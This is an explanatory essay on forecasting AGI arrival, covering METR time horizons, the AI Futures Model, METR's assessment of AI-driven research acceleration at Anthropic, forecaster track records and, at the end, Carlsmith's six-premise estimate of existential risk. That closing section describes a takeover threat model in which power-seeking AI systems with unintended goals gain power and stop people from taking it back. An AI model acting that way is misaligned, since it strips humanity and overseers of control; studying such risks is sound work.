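METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months, which gives a wait of about four years. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported newer estimates of 4 to 4.5 months. At four months, the wait is about 28 months. The table counts from May 2026.

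| Required horizon at 50% success | Doublings from 16 hours | Date if each takes 4 months | Date if each takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours) | 1.3 | October 2026 | February 2027 |
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | September 2028 | June 2030 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | March 2029 | May 2031 |
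| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | October 2029 | May 2032 |

Tripling the required horizon from one year to three delays the projected arrival date by only 6 to 11 months, because the horizon grows exponentially. Changing the doubling time from four months to seven adds 21 months to the one-year row. Requiring a higher success rate also delays the date. Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had a 50% horizon of about 40 hours but an 80% horizon of only about six. On those figures, requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds 2.7 doublings, or 11 to 19 months.

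The calculation also assumes that the doubling time stays constant. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings would take 21 months. If each took 10% more time, seven would take 38 months. In the faster case, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months. People can work on projects of any length, and an AI that could do the same would have an infinite horizon.

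It is hard to tell from past data which curve AI progress is following. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several curves to four measures of ability and checks how well each curve predicts results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures show strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Such a technique could permanently raise the growth rate or produce a temporary burst, and the two would look the same at first.

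A more basic objection concerns the level of ability required for AGI. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argues that METR's original study provides little evidence about when AGI will arrive, although many readers took it to mean within five years. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so the extrapolation is easier to defend for software milestones, and the AI Futures Project has built its forecasts around such milestones.

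### The AI Futures Model

Earlier forecasters extrapolated computing power instead of test results. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used estimates of the computation done by brains and by evolution to guess how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI. Cotra then projected hardware prices, algorithms and spending to estimate when somebody could afford that much. The median estimate was about 2050, which Cotra moved to about 2040 in 2022. By early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, models based on computing power gave central estimates in the 2030s.

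The AI Futures Model keeps computing power as its underlying measure but drops the comparison to brains. It tracks effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method halves the computation needed for a given result, effective compute doubles without any new chips. The projection also depends on an estimate of how much effective compute each milestone requires. The first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Later milestones include the superhuman AI researcher and the top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which matches the best human experts at virtually all cognitive work.

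In the model, effective compute grows faster once AI starts doing some of the research, so later milestones arrive sooner. How much faster depends partly on the AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which experiments to run.

The project first used time horizons to set the requirement for an automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows which horizon is long enough, or whether any finite one is. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo cut his own estimate of the required horizon, at 80% success, from three years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. The model's test results had also steepened the horizon trend, so it brought the forecast forward twice. That is justified only if Opus 4.6 was more useful than its measured horizon implied.

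The three forecasters now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they subtract 1 from the uplift and assume that the result doubles at a steady rate. In August 2026 Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift from an automated coder at 20. The result therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

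Estimates of the current uplift differ widely. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Estimates by Anthropic's staff averaged 4 in an internal survey in April 2026. If the other inputs stay the same, Kokotajlo's date is May 2029 with a starting uplift of 1.2 and September 2027 with a starting uplift of 4. The doubling time matters more. If it is ten months instead of five, his date becomes early 2030.

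The doubling time also comes largely from staff surveys, in which the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Employees may well exaggerate the gain. If they always exaggerate it by the same proportion, the doubling time is still right, but if they have come to exaggerate more over time, the estimate is too short.

The project's other new method uses revenue, on the reasoning that customers pay more for AI that does more valuable work. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April that Anthropic's annualised revenue was still growing tenfold each year after reaching the $10 billion range. That trend can't last long, because three more years of it would bring revenue to $10 trillion, about a third the size of the American economy.

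All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which the forecasters found surprising and somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be more encouraging if different people had chosen the requirements. The same three forecasters judged what horizon, uplift and revenue an automated coder would involve, and they already had expectations about the date.

### Five forecasts in nineteen months

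The project's dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier with each update in 2026.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion in the *AI 2027* scenario | 2027, as a scenario | 2027, as a scenario |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
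| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Except in the 2025 scenario, the dates are medians of very uncertain forecasts. In August, Eli Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. The August forecasts are also conditional on companies going as fast as is technically feasible, and the November forecasts are conditional on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown.

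Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November, less than three months after the previous update. All of them now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and the biggest reason they gave was METR's report on Anthropic.

### METR's report on Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the dangers of its models, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets the threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the cause is plausibly AI doing research rather than extra computing power or other inputs. In August 2026, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said it did not believe it had reached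 the threshold and invited METR to examine that claim.

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Its staff saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing the rest of the evidence, METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

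The result depends heavily on models the public has not seen. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Mowshowitz writes that without them, the chart could show a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, followed by progress at the old pace. Anthropic's estimate in the technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's is higher because it includes the newer models.

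METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had similarly criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, and also for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

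Output is slightly better evidence than opinion. Anthropic's contributors produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output if the code is as good and as concise as before. Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions.

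METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Rodriguez adds that the redactions cover most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, and he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

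METR also gives reasons its estimate could be too high. The index mostly covers tasks that are easy to verify, factors other than AI may have contributed more than METR thinks, and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate could be too low if growth has sped up further in the most recent months.

The report is partly consistent with what Anthropic had said. In its September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, which is below the threshold but compatible with a higher figure. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But METR's estimate of a roughly twofold acceleration covers all causes, and METR attributes less than a doubling to AI. Whether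 Anthropic has met its threshold therefore depends on how much of the doubling must be due to AI, and on whether METR's baseline period was the fastest before AI began to help. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met the threshold. Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it "may imminently meet" it.

### From a faster pace to 2027

Lifland and colleagues convert METR's estimate into a 1.7-times speed-up in progress due to AI. Progress is roughly 0.9 above its old rate of 1, and attributing 80% of that increase to AI gives about 0.7. They stress that this is much more impressive than making every employee 1.7 times as productive. Research also requires computing power for experiments, so if staff become more productive but have the same chips, progress speeds up by less than their productivity does.

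They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in the speed-up that each ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
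| Running the AI Futures Model and keeping only runs with a 1.7 times speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement among the five dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods use overlapping figures from one company, some of which are the self-reports that METR distrusts. The February date also relies on the model's most extreme results, after its ordinary results turned out wrong. It comes from keeping only the runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 times by November, and even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given that less than a 4% chance. The forecasters looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the date became later.

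Most of the revision would be unnecessary if the lower end of METR's range is right. If progress is 1.3 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the speed-up due to AI is about 1.24. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up between 1.15 and 1.3 for 2026, and 1.24 is within that range.

In a later post on the reactions, Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation. If nobody slows down, he would still be surprised not to see something close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028.

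### Whether the feedback sustains itself

A steady twofold speed-up brings the arrival date forward, but the more dramatic forecasts require the speed-up to keep growing as each AI helps to build a better successor. Researchers disagree about whether this will happen, and their views seem to vary with where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed researchers in August and September 2025 and found those at universities more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part, so the difference may not hold more widely.

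Amdahl's law describes how the remaining human work limits the speedup from partial automation. If AI does 90% of the work ten times faster and people do the other 10% at their old speed, the whole process is only about 5.3 times as fast. Even if the AI's share took no time, the process would be only ten times as fast. The speedup therefore depends most on the last tasks that people keep. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that people still set the direction of research and approve the important decisions, and that Anthropic's agents spend about 80% of a typical session waiting for a human. It also reports that the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, so the human share is shrinking.

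Full automation would remove that limit, but the feedback could still fade, as Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR discuss in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026). Suppose the number of chips is fixed, each doubling in the quality of AI software triples total research effort, and each doubling requires twice as much effort as the last. Each doubling then takes two-thirds as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next two take 8 and about 5, and any number of doublings would fit within three years. If each doubling instead raises research effort by only 50%, the doublings take 12, 16 and about 21 months, and progress slows even though AI does more research every year.

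Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks which of these cases METR's findings support, by dividing the loop into three steps:

- Better AI supplies more research labour. Davidson finds the evidence for this much stronger than before.
- More labour produces more total research effort. This fails if researchers run short of computing power for experiments. The speed-up at Anthropic rules out the strictest views of that kind, but the shortage could appear later.
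- More research effort produces better AI. Davidson thinks this step is somewhat stronger than previously believed, because part of the recent acceleration came from progress being easier to make.

Davidson concludes that full automation of AI research is much closer than he had thought, but that an intelligence explosion afterwards is only moderately more likely and "far from inevitable". A reader of the November forecasts can therefore accept a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and still expect slow progress after that.

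### Reasons to expect a later date

Naam objects to the starting level. He puts the time horizon of OpenAI's agents at 16 minutes, at 80% success, which is almost 13 doublings short of a working year. The horizon would reach a working year in early 2031 if each doubling takes four months, or in 2034 if each takes seven. Naam also finds that this horizon is growing more slowly than METR's. His evidence comes from OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic has not released data of the same quality. He and METR could therefore both be right about the companies they examined, in which case the Anthropic trend is a poor guide to the industry. The benchmark scores behind METR's estimate may also be improving faster than the research itself.

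Limits on spending and construction would affect any trend that depends on growing computing power. Suppose the largest training run costs $1 billion today and the cost triples every year. It would reach $81 billion after four years and about $6.6 trillion after eight, more than any company could pay. Chip factories and power stations also take years to build. METR saw no sign of a serious shortage of computing power or data in the next 12 months, though it changed its mind several times and is not confident. These limits are a weak argument against AGI arriving in 2027, but a much stronger one against extending today's growth through the 2030s. If AGI has not arrived before spending levels off, the trend will probably slow, and projected dates after that point would move much later.

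The most sceptical well-known estimate comes from Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders's *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). It lists ten conditions for reaching AGI and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones hold.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
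| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Caution or delay caused by AI itself does not | 90% |
| War does not | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| A severe depression does not | 95% |

Multiplying the ten probabilities gives 0.4%. The usual objection is that people underestimate the later steps in a long chain because they don't fully imagine that the earlier ones have succeeded. For example, if AI were cheap and learned faster than people, investors would compete to pay for chips, power stations and robots, and AI would help to design them. The list can also leave out other routes to the same result. If each of the five technical and industrial conditions had an 80% chance and the other five were unchanged, the product would be 12%, about 30 times as high.

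The exercise still has some value because a list makes each doubt visible, whereas a forecaster who tells a single story about 2027 can just as easily forget the ways it might fail. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also set a demanding milestone, closer to HLMI than to LEAP's AGI. But dropping the requirement for robots raises their estimate only to 0.7%, so the difference in definition explains little of why it is so low. Most of their scepticism came from doubts about cost and learning speed, which can be tested directly against evidence since 2023.

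### Why a superhuman AI researcher is not yet AGI

A system could qualify as a superhuman AI researcher even if it only did AI research inside one company, whereas LEAP's AGI must be on sale and outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In their November forecasts, Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but they give only a 35% to 65% chance that a TED-AI, which would meet the ability requirement in LEAP's definition, will arrive before 2028. These figures assume no deliberate slowdown. A forecaster who picks 50% from that range, and sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent a TED-AI before 2028, should give an overall probability of 35%.

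The system would then have to go on sale, which might take longer than building it. Half of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected companies to keep AI that can do AI research for their own use, and only a fifth expected a public release. The reason they mentioned most often for keeping it internal was the advantage over competitors, followed by the shortage of computing power, since a company can't use the same chips for customers and its own research at the same time.

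## Checking which forecasters have been right

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Half a year earlier, the median expert on the LEAP panel had forecast AGI in 2050. Part of the gap arises because the two milestones differ. A natural way to judge the rest is to check whose past forecasts were right. The existing records cover test scores, revenue and other things that people can check within a few years, so they help only if the people who forecast those well also forecast AGI well.

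### Why nobody has a record on AGI

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes dozens of forecasts with known outcomes, but AGI can arrive only once. Sarma and colleagues add that someone who is well calibrated on precise questions about next year may not be on vague questions about later decades.

Many predictions of human-level AI have failed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala later analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and, according to Sarma and colleagues, could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed. This is a good reason not to trust a date merely because the person giving it builds AI.

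A list of expired AGI predictions is a poor reason to expect AGI later than forecasters say. Until AGI arrives, we can learn that a predicted date was too early, but not that it was too late. Somebody who said in 1965 that AGI would take 300 years may have been badly wrong, but nobody can score that prediction yet. The list would therefore contain only premature predictions even if most forecasters had been too cautious.

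### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also included short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores the forecasts on 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. Four of the 38 were about AI tests, and AI did better on all four than most of the 169 participants had expected.

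| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A reader can turn such numbers into weights by multiplying each group's weight by the probability it gave to what happened. On the Olympiad question, this favours the experts by 8.6 to 2.3, or almost four to one. All four results came from improvements in language models, so anyone who underestimated those in 2022 would have been wrong about all four. Because the results are closer to one surprise than to four, a combined factor between two and four is easier to defend than the factor of about 65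 that would follow if they were independent. With a factor of 65, a reader who had trusted both groups equally should almost ignore the superforecasters on AI.

Superforecasters earned their reputation on subjects other than AI. Most finished in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, and their accuracy persisted for several years. Expecting little change is often sensible in geopolitics, but it led them to make large errors when forecasting AI benchmarks.

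Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. In climate technology, as in AI, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but there their forecasts were less accurate. The experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The AI experts may therefore have done better partly because experts tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which happened to be right for AI.

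Individual participants in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but it still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend. The rules had an advantage, since many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

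*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares more recent forecasts with 18 months of results. It finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most and that experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group that overestimated it, and only slightly. Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the finding suits his view, although he also counts several of his own forecasts as too slow.

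| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | Median LEAP expert: 14% in 2026 | 33% or more, around the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
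| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The largest error was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though full validation could take years. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

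Most of Todd's figures that can be compared with another source agree with it. He gives 40% as the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI gives 40.7%. The exception is LiveCodeBench Pro, where he gives 53% for the same date and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives 33%. These two figures may be based on different models or sets of problems.

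Even 33% was what the median expert had forecast for the end of 2030. The institute concluded that the median expert on its own panel was "substantially underestimating" progress, though this conclusion concerns benchmarks and not the panel's date for AGI. A reader also pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. A score of 33% means that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

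Epoch AI analysed forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, most of whom expected HLMI early. Unlike the groups that underestimated AI progress, this one made errors in both directions. Its median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, which was almost exactly right. It forecast 62% on a set of cybersecurity tasks, and the result was 82%. It forecast 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, and the result was 80.9%. It expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the total was $30.4 billion. It also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

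### How *AI 2027* has fared

The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, made enough precise predictions for its publisher, the AI Futures Project, to compare the pace of actual events with the scenario's. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. SWE-bench Verified scores rose from 72% to 74.5% by the middle of the year, while the scenario predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, to about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the overall pace at 70% to 90%.

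The scenario has AI fully automating programming around the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would take 32 months, until around December 2027. At 70% to 90%, it would happen between March and October 2027. These dates assume a constant pace. When the forecasters allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the 65% estimate moved to mid-2028.

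The forecasters graded their own work. They averaged within categories such as revenue and computing power, then combined those averages to get 65%. A plain average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of them are about computing power. The scenario described what its writers considered the single most likely course of events, but their median dates were later, so they expected actual progress to be somewhat slower than the scenario. The 2025 predictions were the easiest to get right, since some looked only a few months ahead.

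Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 scenario, had earlier written one about the years up to 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of his co-authors calls it "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" as a history of the four years that followed. That is a good result, but the earlier scenario is well known partly because it was fairly accurate, and few people remember inaccurate ones.

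Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast shows how one wrong input can make a long-range model inaccurate. A comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective which found that Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing power. But Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the actual rate was about 200%. Over five years, algorithms would improve about fourfold at the assumed rate and more than 240-fold at the actual one. Cotra based the 30% figure mainly on a study of one fairly easy image-recognition task.

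### Predictions that came too early

The most confident public claims have a worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of them and had graded five by September 2026. The only success was a prediction that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The site marks three others as missed. Elon Musk said AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said it would be writing 90% of code by then, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said AI agents would join the workforce that year.

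The fourth failure is an older forecast from 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. The site grades the claim by employment, which doesn't measure how well AI reads scans.

The site picks the most attention-grabbing claims, so its success rate of one in five isn't typical. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own one-year forecasts and counts 33 (48%) as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Such rates are hard to interpret without knowing how likely the forecaster thought each event was. Being right 48% of the time is a good result for events given a 30% chance but a poor one for events given a 90% chance.

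Todd's milder verdict on company leaders is consistent with these failures because he gives credit for predictions that came true late. He estimates that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. Benchmark scores also don't measure economic effects, and most cautious forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

### Whether benchmark surprises mean an earlier AGI

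The case for moving AGI forecasts earlier is that more computing power, better algorithms and larger investments raise benchmark scores and would also bring AGI closer. Forecasters who expected too little growth in these inputs would predict both higher scores and AGI too late. Todd says this happened to him. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Revenue, a rough guide to usefulness, also beat most forecasts.

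But some errors in benchmark forecasts come from misjudging how scores rise, which a forecaster can do even with a perfect understanding of how far away AGI is. Todd writes that he had not appreciated how scores behave when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a score that has barely moved for a year can suddenly rise quickly.

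Progress on benchmarks may also not carry over to other work. In 2025, many people in the industry hoped that training models on mathematics and programming would make them better at messier tasks. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, it became clear during the year that this was not happening as hoped. AI's reliability in real work has also lagged behind its ability to solve the hardest problems it can handle.

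Other forecasters expect AGI late because they think benchmark scores are weak evidence of how close it is. Epoch AI describes this as a central difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades. Someone with Erdil's view can correctly predict that scores will rise and still not change their forecast date for AGI.

The few direct tests suggest that accuracy on short-range forecasts carries over poorly to long-range ones, or at least nobody has yet shown that it carries over. In Epoch AI's data, people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later scored about the same on their forecasts for 2025. It is also unclear whether AI systems that forecast well on one kind of question do so on others. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but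 a test about a year earlier found them significantly worse at conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the stock market.

Even if these errors carry over to forecasts of AGI, it is unclear how much to correct for them. Todd expected FrontierMath scores to take about five years to reach 97%, and they reached 94% in about one. His forecast for the 80% time horizon was roughly on schedule, and his forecast for revenue may prove too high. If he had also expected AGI in 20 years, correcting for the FrontierMath error would reduce that to four years, while correcting for the time-horizon error would leave it at 20.

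The surprises justify a somewhat earlier date, mostly for milestones that consist largely of programming and mathematics. A superhuman AI researcher is the clearest example. These surprises are much weaker evidence about HLMI, which includes physical work. How much to correct a forecast also depends on when it was made. In spring 2026, when the LEAP panel estimated a date for AGI, many of these surprises had already happened, and its members had already raised their expectations of AI's impact.

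### Forecasts that affect the outcome, and forecasters who share sources

Forecasts can change what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling became a target for the industry, and Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. Sarma and colleagues think AGI forecasts could work similarly, because early dates attract money and talent. Such forecasts could also alarm governments into slowing the technology down, which would make a sound forecast look wrong. The AI Futures Project's August forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so if companies go slower, nobody will be able to score those forecasts fairly.

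Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and AI companies, who share social networks, can make the same mistakes. Some of the people who evaluate forecasts also have ties to forecasters. Epoch AI wrote its analysis of the 2025 forecasts with the AI Futures Project, and Todd reviews the results of a panel to which he belongs.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is r, their average is worth as much as this many independent forecasters:

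n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, or 2.7 if the correlation is 0.3. Nobody knows the true correlation for AGI forecasts, but it is unlikely to be close to zero.

### A rule for weighting forecasts

The best starting point for forecasting a measurable quantity a year or two ahead is to extend the current trend, then adjust the result towards the median forecast of a large and varied group. To forecast AGI's arrival, a reader can begin by giving equal weight to each group that reached its view separately, whatever its size. AI experts then deserve about twice the weight of superforecasters on what AI will be able to do. Past forecasts give no reason to favour the experts on how quickly the economy will change.

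A company leader's predicted date is best treated as the early end of a range. If Todd's estimate applies, something promised in two years will take two to six years. However, he based the estimate on claims about the near future, and there is no evidence that it works for AGI.

These weights change the combined forecast only modestly. If superforecasters give AGI a 20% chance by 2040 and AI experts give it 50%, weighting the two groups equally produces 35%. Giving the experts twice the weight produces 40%, and giving them four times the weight produces 44%.

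The two-to-one weighting also rests largely on a single surprise about language models, and a few years of slow progress could reverse it. The next large set of tournament questions is due to be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the experts' weight relative to the superforecasters' should rise ninefold. If he doesn't, it should fall by only about 8%, because both groups thought he probably wouldn't.

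The rule does not extend to the danger from AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament participants' short-range accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks and found that the correlations were all close to zero.

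## Estimating the chance of catastrophe if AGI is built

Forecasters' past records don't show whose estimate of the danger from AGI to trust, so a reader has to look at how people arrived at their estimates. Some people break the path to catastrophe into steps, assign each step a probability, and multiply the probabilities. Others ask a group of people for the overall probability.

### Carlsmith's six premises

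Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the best-known estimate that breaks the risk into steps. Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, considered only one route to existential catastrophe, in which people lose control of AI systems that seek power.

He calls the dangerous kind APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware". They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They make and carry out plans, and they model the world well enough to predict what they could do with power over people. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal, so an APS system with goals its developers did not intend might try to gain power and stop people from taking it back.

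Each premise has a deadline of 2070, and each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability | All premises so far | The same, given the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 32% |
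| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 21% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 7.9% |

The third premise concerns the technical difficulty of building a safe APS system. Carlsmith expects a perfectly safe one to be very hard to build, because developers choose AI systems by testing how they behave and don't directly control or understand the systems' goals. He still gives the premise a probability of only 40%, because developers may not need a perfectly safe system. One that avoids seeking power in the situations it actually encounters would be enough, and training that penalises visible power-seeking might do much to produce such a system.

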